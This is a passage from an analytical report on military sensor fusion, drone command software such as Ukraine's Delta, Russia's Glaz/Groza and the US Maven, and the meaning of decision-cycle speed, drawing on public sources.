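Using different kinds of sensor helps because a plywood tank may look right to a camera but has no warm engine for a thermal sensor to detect. However, the enemy can try to deceive several sensors at once. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) lists inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and heat-masking cloaks in use in Ukraine. He also recalls that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. It is fair to assume that sensors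 err independently when the errors are accidental, but this is a poor assumption when an enemy knows which sensors he faces.

Commanders can also make a camera's alerts more reliable by choosing where to look. If radio bearings point to a wood where one object in five is military, instead of one in 50, 83 percent of the camera's alerts there will be right. This is one reason to send a drone to the source of a radio intercept instead of having it search at random.

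### Measured gains from combining sensors

Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues (2025), in *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder*, measured the effect outdoors with a small radar and a directional microphone. They flew four models of commercial drone, recorded about 2,000 samples of each and 2,400 with no drone, and trained one program on both sensors' data. In quiet conditions, the microphone alone detected whether a drone was present with 99.88 percent accuracy, the radar alone with 76.55 percent, and the two together with 100 percent, so the radar added almost nothing to detection.

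Fusion added a lot once the researchers mixed heavy artificial noise into the data. The microphone's accuracy in detecting drones fell to 77.76 percent, while the combination still reached 93.56 percent. Telling the four models apart was much harder under the same noise. The microphone alone was right about 25 percent of the time, roughly the same as guessing, and the combination 39 percent. Fusion therefore kept detection largely reliable but not classification, and a commander needs both before striking anything. The perfect scores also come from four familiar drones in one set of recordings, so they are weak evidence of how the program would handle a model it has never encountered.

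Different sensors can also cover different parts of a flight. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) tracked a drone with a radar and a network of radio receivers. The radar worked best when the drone was close, and the receivers worked best in the first half of the flight, where the radar performed poorly. A statistical test removed implausible readings from the receivers' data. The remaining 125 readings had an average error of 25.8 metres and a maximum error of 113.9 metres, which is accurate enough to point a camera but not to aim a gun.

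Many published accuracy figures cover single sensors because fusion is hard to test. The revised version of *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a design that combines radio, sound and video, gives no accuracy for the combined system because the recordings for each sensor came from separate collections, so the three sensors never observed the same drone at the same time. The sound detector scored 98.12 percent, but a crude statistical method reached 93.25 percent on the same recordings, probably because the clips without drones came from unrelated sources and would have sounded different even apart from the missing drone noise.

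Its radio detector missed 13 of the 1,776 short recordings that contained a drone and raised false alarms on 14 of the 384 that did not. Those results are strong, but four-fifths of the test recordings contained a drone. If only one in 1,000 did, as might be the case over a quiet town, fewer than 3 percent of the detector's alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

### On the drone or in a distant centre

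A centre with mains power can run the largest recognition models, compare readings from hundreds of sensors and check new images against old ones, but the links that bring it those readings have limited capacity. A compressed video stream takes several million bits a second, so a few hundred drones could fill a fast fibre connection. Radio links at the front carry far less, and jamming may cut them completely. Sending images away and waiting for an answer also takes time, and this delay matters far more for an FPV drone in the last seconds of its dive than for a parked howitzer.

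Processing sensor data on the drone avoids dependence on a communications link, and Steckler treats resistance to jamming as the main attraction of onboard autonomy. But onboard processing adds weight and uses electricity. Every additional sensor needs power and computing capacity, which he thinks larger aircraft can provide but the small, expendable drones common in Ukraine cannot. A drone working alone also cannot compare its readings with readings from elsewhere.

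The survey of drone detection distinguishes three ways to divide the work. Sensors can send raw data, which preserves the most information; extracted features, such as the main frequencies in a sound; or only their own preliminary decisions. A message with an object's type, position, time and confidence needs perhaps a thousand bits, so it can be sent over a link that could not carry video.

This saving leaves the centre unable to re-examine the images, because it never received them. If a drone's software labels a combine harvester as a rocket launcher, the map shows a rocket launcher. A hundred drones with the same software may all make that mistake, and a centre that treats their reports as independent will become more confident in the wrong label with each one.

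### Where the 30 percent gap comes from

Steckler writes that the best object detectors available on small devices perform "roughly 30 percent worse than their lab-based variants". His source appears to be *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), a review of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors. The review doesn't state the figure, but it can be calculated from the tables.

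The tables compare detectors on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The score, out of 100, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places boxes accurately around them and raises fewer false alarms. The smallest version of YOLO26 scores 39.8 to 40.3, which is 29 to 30 percent lower than the 56.5 scored by the top detector in the tables, a larger model called DEIM-D-FINE.

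The gap is between a small model and a different, larger one tested on the same photographs. It is not a 30 percent drop in one detector's performance after it was moved from a laboratory to a drone. The score also cannot be converted directly into missed targets, because a score of 40 does not mean that a detector finds 40 percent of the objects.

The size of the gap also depends on the computer. The medium version of YOLO26 scores 51.5, only 9 percent below the top score, but needs 220 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 39 for the smallest version. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour flies six metres in 220 milliseconds and one metre in 39. A graphics processor such as the Jetson Orin in the V2U shortens both times, so a drone that carries one does not have to use the smallest model.

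The cheapest chips do far worse. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) compiles results for microcontrollers, the tiny processors found in household appliances. At their fastest settings, they scored only 7 to 17, even though the test was more lenient about where the boxes were placed, and they still took 100 to 660 milliseconds per image.

Thirty percent is thus probably too pessimistic for a drone with a good onboard computer and too optimistic for one with a very cheap chip. The figure also doesn't account for battlefield conditions. Sapkota and Karkee warn that detectors can lose much of their accuracy in unfamiliar light, weather or terrain, or with a different camera. This problem affects both large and small models, and Steckler points out that armies have little suitable data to correct it.

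### Ukraine's acoustic network

Sky Fortress is the best-documented large sensor network in the war, though much of the documentation comes from its supporters. Its representatives told a London conference attended by the defence publisher Janes that deployment of thousands of sensors began in the winter of 2022. Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) reports that there were almost 10,000 by July 2024, each costing under $500. *Sky Fortress*, a later article from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, put the number at 14,000 and said NATO had committed money for 15,000 newer ones.

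The network combines sound with radar data and sends the result to crews in pickup trucks with tablets and anti-aircraft guns, who drive to the drone's expected path and shoot it down. UNITED24 Media reports that in one large attack the system helped the crews and other Ukrainian forces intercept 80 of 84 drones. That result reflects the whole defence, including the gunners, and a single attack may well be a favourable example.

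According to the same article, Ukraine tracks 20 percent of the targets entering its airspace by sound alone. If that figure is right, Ukraine would lose about a fifth of its tracks without the microphones, and it has no second kind of sensor to catch mistakes about those targets.

Other claims are harder to accept. *Team 6 Acoustic Lily Pads Final Report* (2024), a paper on a missile-defence advocacy group's website, credits the network with detecting 99.6 percent of Shahed-type drones and cruise missiles. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many flew over, including those no microphone picked up. Davis reports a false-positive rate of zero, which may be true of test recordings but is unlikely across a country. If 14,000 sensors each produced one classification every ten seconds, they would produce about 121 million a day, and an error rate of one in a million would still cause about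 121 false alarms. Comparing readings from neighbouring masts should remove most of these, because a motorbike is audible at only one or two of them.

It is also unclear which network Davis measured. He treats Sky Fortress as a new name for Zvook, an earlier Ukrainian project, while UNITED24 Media describes them as separate networks and says Zvook covers 5 percent of the country. Both report that accuracy fell by only 3 percent when Russia altered the sound of its drones. Davis adds that the developers then regained the lost accuracy by retraining the software on the new sound.

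The sensors emit nothing that would reveal their position, and the rest keep working if a few are lost. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a note from NATO's assistance mission for Ukraine, names decoys and cyberattacks as the main weaknesses. The note is a weak source because it was partly written with AI and says both that Ukraine needs to expand to 12,500 sensors and that it already has 14,000. Janes' account suggests another weakness, since the phones send their data over local mobile networks, which can fail in a long blackout.

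Better evidence may come from Lithuania. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026) reports that the country is deploying a trial version of SkyFortress to measure how well it detects and identifies low-flying drones. The trial version uses radio signals as well as sound.

### Drones, satellites, radio and citizens' reports

According to CSIS, Delta, the software behind Ukraine's shared battlefield map, takes in data from acoustic arrays along with video from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellite images, electronic warfare feeds, allied intelligence and reports that civilians submit through chatbots such as eVorog. Sources told Janes that Sky Fortress feeds Virazh, a separate command network for air defence, so there may be a separate picture for each kind of user.

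In a hypothetical case, a resident of an occupied village reports through the chatbot that soldiers have parked six trucks at a grain depot. She may know whose trucks they are, which no satellite image can show, but her message may be hours old. A satellite image from that morning shows six large vehicles, and radio monitoring places a military transmitter within a kilometre of the depot. An officer now has good reason to send a drone, whose camera can show what is there at that moment.

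If the depot is empty when the drone arrives, the earlier reports may have been correct but out of date. If the trucks are there, the officer has up to four pieces of evidence, though there may be fewer than appear on the map. An allied report that also mentions six trucks would look like a fifth, but it would not be separate evidence if the ally's analysts had bought the same satellite image.

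## Command software that assigns tasks to uncrewed systems

An officer who decides to send a drone to the grain depot still has to choose which drone, keep it clear of other aircraft and friendly jammers, and find out what its crew saw. She could manage this by radio with three drones, but Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to Bondar and Mande, too many to coordinate by voice. Command software, which some analysts call the orchestration layer, maintains the shared picture, keeps friendly traffic apart and assigns tasks to people and machines.

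### Matching drones to tasks

Suppose two drones are in the air and an officer wants a look at two places. The table gives the minutes each drone needs.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 6 | 12 |

Assigning the quickest pairing of drone and task first can lead to a longer total time. For example, drone A takes 4 minutes on task 1 and 5 on task 2, while drone B takes 6 and 12. The quickest pairing is drone A with task 1, which leaves drone B with task 2, for a total of 16 minutes. Swapping the tasks reduces the total to 11 minutes, because drone A is only 2 minutes faster than drone B on task 1 but 7 minutes faster on task 2.

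There are two ways to assign two drones to two tasks, one task each, but 3,628,800 ways to assign ten to ten and more than two billion billion ways to assign 20 to 20. Mathematicians call finding the best one the assignment problem, and software can solve it without trying every combination. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn published one method, the Hungarian algorithm, in 1955. With modern versions of it, doubling the number of drones and tasks multiplies the work by only about eight.

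Deciding what to minimise is harder. If task 1 is to find a truck that will reach a wood in five minutes, only drone A arrives in time, and the 16-minute plan is the right one. Even without a deadline, delay may matter more on one task than on the other. If a minute on task 1 counts *w* times as much as a minute on task 2, the quickest-first plan totals 4*w* + 12 weighted minutes and the other plan 6*w* + 5. The totals are equal when *w* is 3.5, and above that the quickest-first plan is better. The flight times don't determine *w*, so someone has to choose it, and that choice makes a large part of the decision in advance.

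Real assignments also depend on batteries, warheads and radio coverage, and new tasks keep arriving. Software that recalculates its plan every few seconds could turn the same drone around repeatedly. Designers can prevent this by adding a penalty for each change, so that a drone stays on its task unless the gain from switching is large.

### Separation, approval and lost links

Drones can interfere with each other's flights. For example, two pilots on the same frequency may both lose their video. To address this problem and friendly jamming, Ukraine's developers created Mission Control, an application within Delta, early in the full-scale war. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* compares it to an Excel spreadsheet in which operators book each flight by time, target location and type of mission. Crews can also use it to divide up zones of responsibility and plan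 routes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*. Another application, UA DroneID, identifies drones as friendly or hostile so that Ukrainian troops do not shoot down their own.

If a strike needs approval, the software has to send the request to an officer authorised to grant it, with the picture, position and age of the sighting. The request also needs an expiry time, because a strike approved ten minutes after a moving truck was sighted may hit an empty stretch of road. Other units then need to know that somebody is dealing with the target. Delta's Target Hub module lets users create, rank and assign targets and see which ones a neighbouring unit is already handling, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions* explains.

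Lost links are harder to handle. Suppose drone A is on its five-minute flight to task 2 and goes silent after three minutes. The software has its last position and planned route but cannot distinguish a crash from a jammed radio. Sending another drone at once could result in two arriving, while waiting indefinitely could mean that none does. One solution is to put task 2 back on the list after a time limit, say at minute seven. This requires giving drone A a matching instruction before launch, such as to turn for home if it has had no contact by minute six, so that it is out of the way when its replacement arrives.

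When a drone assigned to a strike goes silent, it is safer for the software to return the task to an officer than to pass it straight to the next drone. The silent drone may already have carried out the strike, and a second one could kill people who came to help the wounded, whereas a mistake over which drone has a reconnaissance task wastes some battery.

Users can also lose their connection. Delta runs on servers in other countries, out of reach of Russian missiles, so it depends on internet access. At the front, that access comes mostly through Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, according to CSIS's study of Delta.

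### What the main systems do by themselves

| System | Origin | Users | Main inputs | What the software does by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (Ukraine) | Volunteers, 2016; now the defence ministry | All levels of command | Drone video, satellites, fixed sensors, soldiers' and civilians' reports | Marks equipment in video, sends alerts |
| Glaz/Groza (Russia) | Developers outside government, about 2023 | Drone crews and artillery | Drone video and position data | Calculates how to aim the guns |
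| Svod (Russia) | Defence ministry, from 2024 | Platoons and upwards | Satellite images, maps, weather, air and ground reports | Filters and ranks information |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Pentagon AI project; software from Palantir | Every combatant command | Intelligence from many sources | Analyses data to support decisions |
| Next Generation Command and Control (US) | Army programme, 2025 | Units trying prototypes | Army sensors and units' own data | Varies between prototypes |

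Based on public evidence, none of these systems chooses a target, picks a weapon for it and orders the strike without human involvement. Their makers may want to give them more autonomy. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, lists AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents" among the priority projects in its AI strategy.

### Delta

The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers fighting in eastern Ukraine, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023. By 2024, according to CSIS, soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Each object has an image and a source, so a gunner who doubts a sighting can contact the person who reported it. Users can also set an alert for an area or type of object. Their level of command determines what they can see.

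Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, later ordered the armed forces to use Delta at every level. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, the system supports attacks on more than 2,000 targets a day.

In January 2026 his successor, Mykhailo Fedorov, issued a similar order for Mission Control. Every drone crew must now enter its drone type, launch point, route and mission, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. In return, the ministry abolished two older reports that had taken busy units several hours of spreadsheet work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* lists logistics and evacuation among the mission types, alongside reconnaissance, strikes and mining. A commander can therefore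 see supply runs and attacks in the same system.

Mission Control had existed for years before the ministry spent two months getting everybody to use it. The ministry describes those two months as the deployment, and says that such a process typically takes years. Counts of the application's use are hard to compare. CSIS gave 106,000 planned missions a month in 2024, while the ministry gave 900 completed missions a day, or about 27,000 a month, when it opened the application to all Delta users. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026), whose title means "ninefold growth", reports that crews had logged more than three million strike missions by October. Compulsory reporting probably explains part of that growth.

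Delta is less automatic than descriptions of it often suggest. Bondar and Mande quote the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, who told senators that Delta joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. Yet in 2024 it was not fully integrated with Kropyva, a map application popular with Ukrainian gunners, and in January 2026 the ministry was still planning an artillery version of Mission Control. AI in Delta marks enemy equipment in video, but according to the ministry, people create the targets, assign them and plan the flights. In the example of the two drones, Delta would show the officer both drones and both tasks, and she would match them herself.

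It can still coordinate a varied fleet. At an exercise in Portugal in September 2024, the Ukrainian navy used it to run more than 50 uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and underwater craft together.

### Glaz/Groza and Svod

Russian units began the war with civilian software. They used AlpineQuest, a hiking map app, for planning until a version with hidden spyware circulated in early 2025. They shared drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers, which the Russian authorities banned in 2024. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how developers outside government built replacements. The most important is Glaz/Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm"). CSIS says its developer is unknown, but The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that a company, Media Effect, holds the patents.

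Glaz runs on the drone's remote control. The operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks, and Glaz sends the coordinates to a teammate's tablet. Groza, on the tablet, uses firing tables to calculate the range, direction and barrel elevation for a gun or mortar. A fire direction officer passes these to the crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the impact, and Groza calculates the correction.

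Groza's developers have since added a planner for drone flights. Units can use it to reserve frequencies in their area, plot routes that keep the drone within radio range, and keep a list of available drones. Like Mission Control, the planner is a response to friendly jamming and competition for frequencies.

Defence minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, the Russian defence ministry's own system, in August 2025. By December, the Russian news site www1.ru (2025) had reported his statement that a trial with the "Center" group of forces had succeeded and that Svod would link officers from platoon level upwards. An earlier Russian system with similar aims reached production by 2018 but suffered from unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. CSIS considers it unclear whether Svod is new or a reworking of older projects.

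According to *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short paper from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Russia's Svod mostly filters data and ranks targets, despite its reputation as an AI system. The paper also warns that jamming could quickly remove Svod's advantage if the system depends on central servers or satellite links. The announced success of Svod's trial is weak evidence because the ministry that built the system also judged the trial.

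Under Russian doctrine for command systems, AI processes sensor data and forecasts how a battle might go, while commanders make the decisions. But Russia has also fielded drones such as the V2U, which probably select some targets themselves.

### Maven and Next Generation Command and Control

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that has since closed. Palantir, an American data company, supplies the software. US combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as Europe, or for a function, such as transport. By March 2026 all of them used Maven's digital map, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

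That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he also told them to move its administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

Maven overlaps only partly with Delta. According to Bondar and Mande, its makers designed it for intelligence and targeting, and it does not plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones in real time. Bondar and Mande expect it to have difficulty as the Pentagon uses it for more of these tasks.

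The US Army has its own Maven contract, but in July 2025 it also launched Next Generation Command and Control, with teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril building prototypes. The Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force have their own integration projects, and drone makers supply command software that works best with their own aircraft. Bondar and Mande regard all this as duplication. Some of it may be useful competition, at least while the army is comparing prototypes, but it becomes a problem if an army drone finds a ship and cannot pass the target to a navy missile. In May 2026 the army brought manufacturers together at Fort Carson in Colorado to make their systems exchange data, which suggests that many still could not.

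### Britain, Germany and China

Asgard is a British Army programme that connects sensors, AI software and strike weapons. The army tried it in Estonia in May 2025, during Exercise Hedgehog. Asgard is part of a wider "digital targeting web" that the government plans to have in 2027 for more than £1 billion. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but this does not settle whether a person must approve each strike.

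Germany's Uranos KI (KI is German for AI) combines data from drones and other sensors for the brigade Germany is stationing in Lithuania. As publicly described, it is mainly a reconnaissance system and assigns few or no tasks. The German army has also tried Ukraine's Delta in drone exercises, according to *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System* (Safronov, 2026).

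Much less is public about China. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress describe an "integrated command platform" that gives Chinese units a shared picture. They also describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in an enemy's forces for Chinese units to strike. These reports are a rival's account, mostly of doctrine, and do not establish which tasks Chinese software assigns or who approves its suggestions.

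### Building up from the front line or down from a concept

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the American plan for linking all the services and their allies. Officials began with the goal that any sensor should be able to send data to any commander or weapon, and have been working from there towards software for the user. Delta's developers, by contrast, started with a map that soldiers wanted and kept adding to it.

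Bondar and Mande argue for the Ukrainian order, which connects modern drones and sensors first and older equipment later. They say this is easier than the reverse. They also argue that software for war improves fastest when the people fighting use it daily and request new features, whereas a grand concept takes years to reach them. They conclude that the United States should build for uncrewed systems from the start instead of concentrating on connecting old systems to each other.

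Delta's record supports the first premise. Its developers released more than 30 updates in 2022, and they built Mission Control because of friendly jamming. Delta later gained connections to Link 16 (NATO's data link for aircraft and other weapons) and to Poland's Topaz artillery system. Real Clear Defense (2026) calls the link with Topaz the "gold standard" for joint operations.

Russia may offer better evidence, because it tried both approaches. Its defence ministry spent about two decades on a single command system for all the armed forces, with detailed standards and a domestic operating system, then largely set it aside for narrower tools such as Glaz/Groza. However, CSIS attributes much of the failure to state institutes that lacked software skills and gathered users' requirements on paper questionnaires, so a better organisation might have made the same plan work.

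There is also a good case for top-down development. A platoon will ask for a clearer map but has no reason to ask that its drone be able to guide a navy missile, so someone above both the army and the navy has to require it. The United States also has ships and aircraft that it will keep for decades, and it has no front line where troops report problems every day. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Bryan Daugherty, a former US Marine who worked in Ukraine, accepts that NATO's slower procurement prevents waste, helps allies' equipment work together and preserves civilian oversight. He considers it reasonable in peacetime but harmful when survival depends on rapid change. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* raises the question of whether Ukraine's bottom-up advances can last without more standardisation.

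Volunteers designed Delta around soldiers' needs, but it took orders from ministers to make the whole force use it and to abolish the reports that competed with it. Bondar and Mande also want a single American system that every service must adopt, even if each would prefer its own, and only a top-down decision could bring that about. They make a strong case for how to design the software but do not show that the services would adopt a common system without being ordered to.

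In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding its investments in CJADC2 or measuring progress.

In *Unalone and Unafraid*, a study for the Hudson Institute, Patt and Clark observe that a cheap uncrewed vehicle is useful mainly in combination with other systems, because it does only a few things and can hardly defend itself. For example, a small boat might carry a sonar, a drone might relay its data, and a destroyer might supply the torpedo. Patt and Clark argue that if every combination requires a special engineering project, the services will use uncrewed systems only to replace crewed ones in existing jobs.

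Patt and Clark therefore want a routine process called "mission integration". A commander names a current problem, and a team looks for available machines that could solve it together. The team buys a few, connects their software, tests them and refines the combination in the field. Tactics change to suit the machines, much as warehouses rearrange work to suit robots instead of waiting for a robot that can replace a person. Patt and Clark would keep the slower, top-down process for crewed ships and aircraft. This division seems sensible, because a navy can replace a disappointing drone boat within months but must keep a destroyer for 30 years or more.

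### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Since late 2025 the Pentagon has created several bodies to buy and direct uncrewed systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator, an earlier drive to field cheap drones in large numbers. Its initial budget was $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much. In July 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that a single manager run uncrewed systems programmes and report directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

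In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit under an existing combatant command. On 30 September he instead announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command and be led by a four-star officer (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would also have "service-like authorities", which normally cover matters such as buying equipment and training people. Hegseth said he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

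A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They report directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the one-page memo they issued on 30 November, which has these deadlines:

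- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, when the command can begin some of its work

A new combatant command needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass it, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, though that would probably produce a weaker command than the one Hegseth announced. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the command's start-up funds are to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

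Bondar and Mande had hoped that an organisation built around the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would supply the missing shared software. The new command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems with industry, and the published version does not mention common command software. Maven belongs to the chief AI office, and Next Generation Command and Control belongs to the army. Unless Hegseth gives the new command authority over such programmes, it could buy many drones and still depend on other offices for the software that directs them.

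### Who should own the software

Bondar and Mande think the state should own its command software. They reason that the side with the better software will win more engagements, and that a private owner could change or withdraw it because of a chief executive's decision or a scandal. They add that an ally might reject a company's product for reasons unrelated to its military value. They conclude that a company should no more own such an important capability than it should own the nuclear arsenal. Private firms would still write the software. The nuclear comparison fits this arrangement well, since contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories for the government.

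Companies already have working command software, while a state-owned replacement would take time to build. Maven, for example, reached every combatant command as a Palantir product. Larger contracts can also make buying from vendors simpler. In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) replaced more than 120 purchasing arrangements for Anduril's technology with one contract, to cut costs and speed up delivery. But a single large contract may make it harder to leave the supplier.

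CSIS's study of Delta finds that state ownership brought bureaucratic limits on hiring engineers and changing rules. Work has still gone faster under the ministry than under the volunteers alone, probably largely because of the urgency of the war.

Private companies supplied Ukraine with AI and data tools early in the war. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes Ukraine's development of its own system, Delta, partly to a wish for direct sovereign control. Ukraine owns Delta's code, but foreign companies could still cut off the servers it runs on or the satellite links that connect it to the front.

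Patt and Clark propose an arrangement between the two, in which the government would own the interfaces (the agreed formats in which a drone reports its position or accepts a task) and vendors would write the software on either side. The Pentagon could then replace a vendor without rebuilding every drone's connection. But owning the interfaces would not let officers see how a vendor's software ranks tasks. In the two-drone example, they would see which drone went where but not the value of *w* used to decide it. An armed force that buys its command software should at least insist on the right to inspect and set such values itself.

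Ukraine is now trying to share ownership of Delta with allies. Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the centre that develops it, told Allison (2026, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*) that partner countries would receive the source code and regular updates and could add their own features. Ukrainian companies are due to get access by the end of 2026, and the first foreign country in 2027.

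That country will be Germany. On 24 November the Ukrainian ministry announced that the two defence ministers had signed a letter of intent in Berlin, which leaves the technical and legal terms to a later agreement. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026), Germany will get no Ukrainian combat data, so its forces will have to supply data for the map from their own sensors. With the source code, Germany could keep its version running if the partnership ended, but it would lose the updates that come from Ukrainian units' use of Delta in combat. Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users to test Delta before relying on it in operations.

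## What a shorter decision cycle is and what it has delivered

When officers and manufacturers say command software brings "speed", they can mean any of three quantities, and a system can improve one while another stays the same or gets worse.

### Three meanings of speed

Most people use "decision cycle" to mean the time from detecting a single target to striking it. This time matters most when the target is moving, like a truck heading for cover. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to cut it to "single-digit minutes" for newly found targets, according to Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

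Speed can also mean throughput, the number of targets a force can process in a day. A headquarters can raise its throughput by adding analysts, even if each target takes as long as before. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that US Army leaders want units with Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. That averages one decision every 3.6 seconds, but 67 officers working in parallel could reach the goal even if each decision took an officer four minutes.

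A commander may care more about how fast she can change a plan. American staffs plan each day's air missions on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. They can redirect a bomber already in the air, but reworking all of the next day's missions takes much longer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks AI tools could shorten the cycle. It found that the main obstacle is getting access to data, not writing the software. Individual units hold much of the information, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit lays out differently.

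### Why faster detection moves the delay to approval

Suppose a headquarters takes 20 minutes to deal with a target, and new software makes detecting the target and processing the data ten times faster.

| Step | Minutes before | Share | Minutes after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 8 | 40% | 0.8 | 11% |
| Process | 6 | 30% | 0.6 | 8% |
| Approve | 4 | 20% | 4 | 54% |
| Engage | 2 | 10% | 2 | 27% |
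| Total | 20 | | 7.4 | |

The whole cycle becomes 2.7 times faster, not ten times. The officer who approves the strike takes as long as before, but her step now takes up more than half of the total time.

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If software speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the original time. Here *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 10, which gives 0.37. Even instant detection and processing would leave six minutes. Making those two steps a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only another 1.3 minutes, while halving the approval time would save two. A commander who wants more speed therefore has a reason to pressure the approving officer.

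Throughput, unlike total time, depends on the slowest step and not on the sum of the steps. With one team at each step, the old headquarters could detect a target every eight minutes, or 7.5 an hour, and the later steps kept up. The new software can detect 75 an hour, but the officer can approve only 15. If the software finds that many, 60 targets will be waiting after the first hour, and the newest will wait about four hours. Throughput has doubled, but that target takes far longer than the original 20 minutes. The headquarters could add officers, discard most detections or approve targets in batches, and each option changes what approval means.

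### Detection-to-strike times are mostly claims

In a 2020 exercise in Arizona called Project Convergence, the US Army connected satellites, drones and guns through software that picked out targets and proposed a weapon for each. Army officials said this cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. British officials have claimed a time of under a minute for Asgard, their network of sensors and strike weapons.

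Both figures are claims by the organisations that ran the trials, and what they measure depends on when timing started and stopped. A howitzer shell takes about a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away, so a shorter time for artillery at that range must exclude the shell's flight. It may also exclude other steps, such as the time before anyone pointed a sensor at the right place.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2025 that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time "from sensing to target engagement" from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. He specified where the timing starts and ends, but his claim covers only one cell in one exercise, and his agency supplied the software.

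Claims from the Iran war are vaguer. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the American campaign, said AI tools could turn processes that took hours or even days "into seconds". He did not specify the processes, and DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems. Software can certainly search a day of drone video in far less than a day. Vision of Humanity treats his statement as apparent confirmation that American forces have reached 1,000 decisions an hour, but the time an unnamed process takes does not show how many decisions those forces make in an hour.

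Some wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes an American targeting cell that passed information to the Ukrainians in 2022. She says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting to send a weapon. This describes the fastest cases and doesn't show how long the process usually took.

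Measuring the decision cycle properly would require a record of every target detected, including those that escaped. An average over completed strikes makes any headquarters look faster than it is, because it omits targets, such as trucks, that reached cover when the cycle was too slow.

### Targets per day in the Iran war

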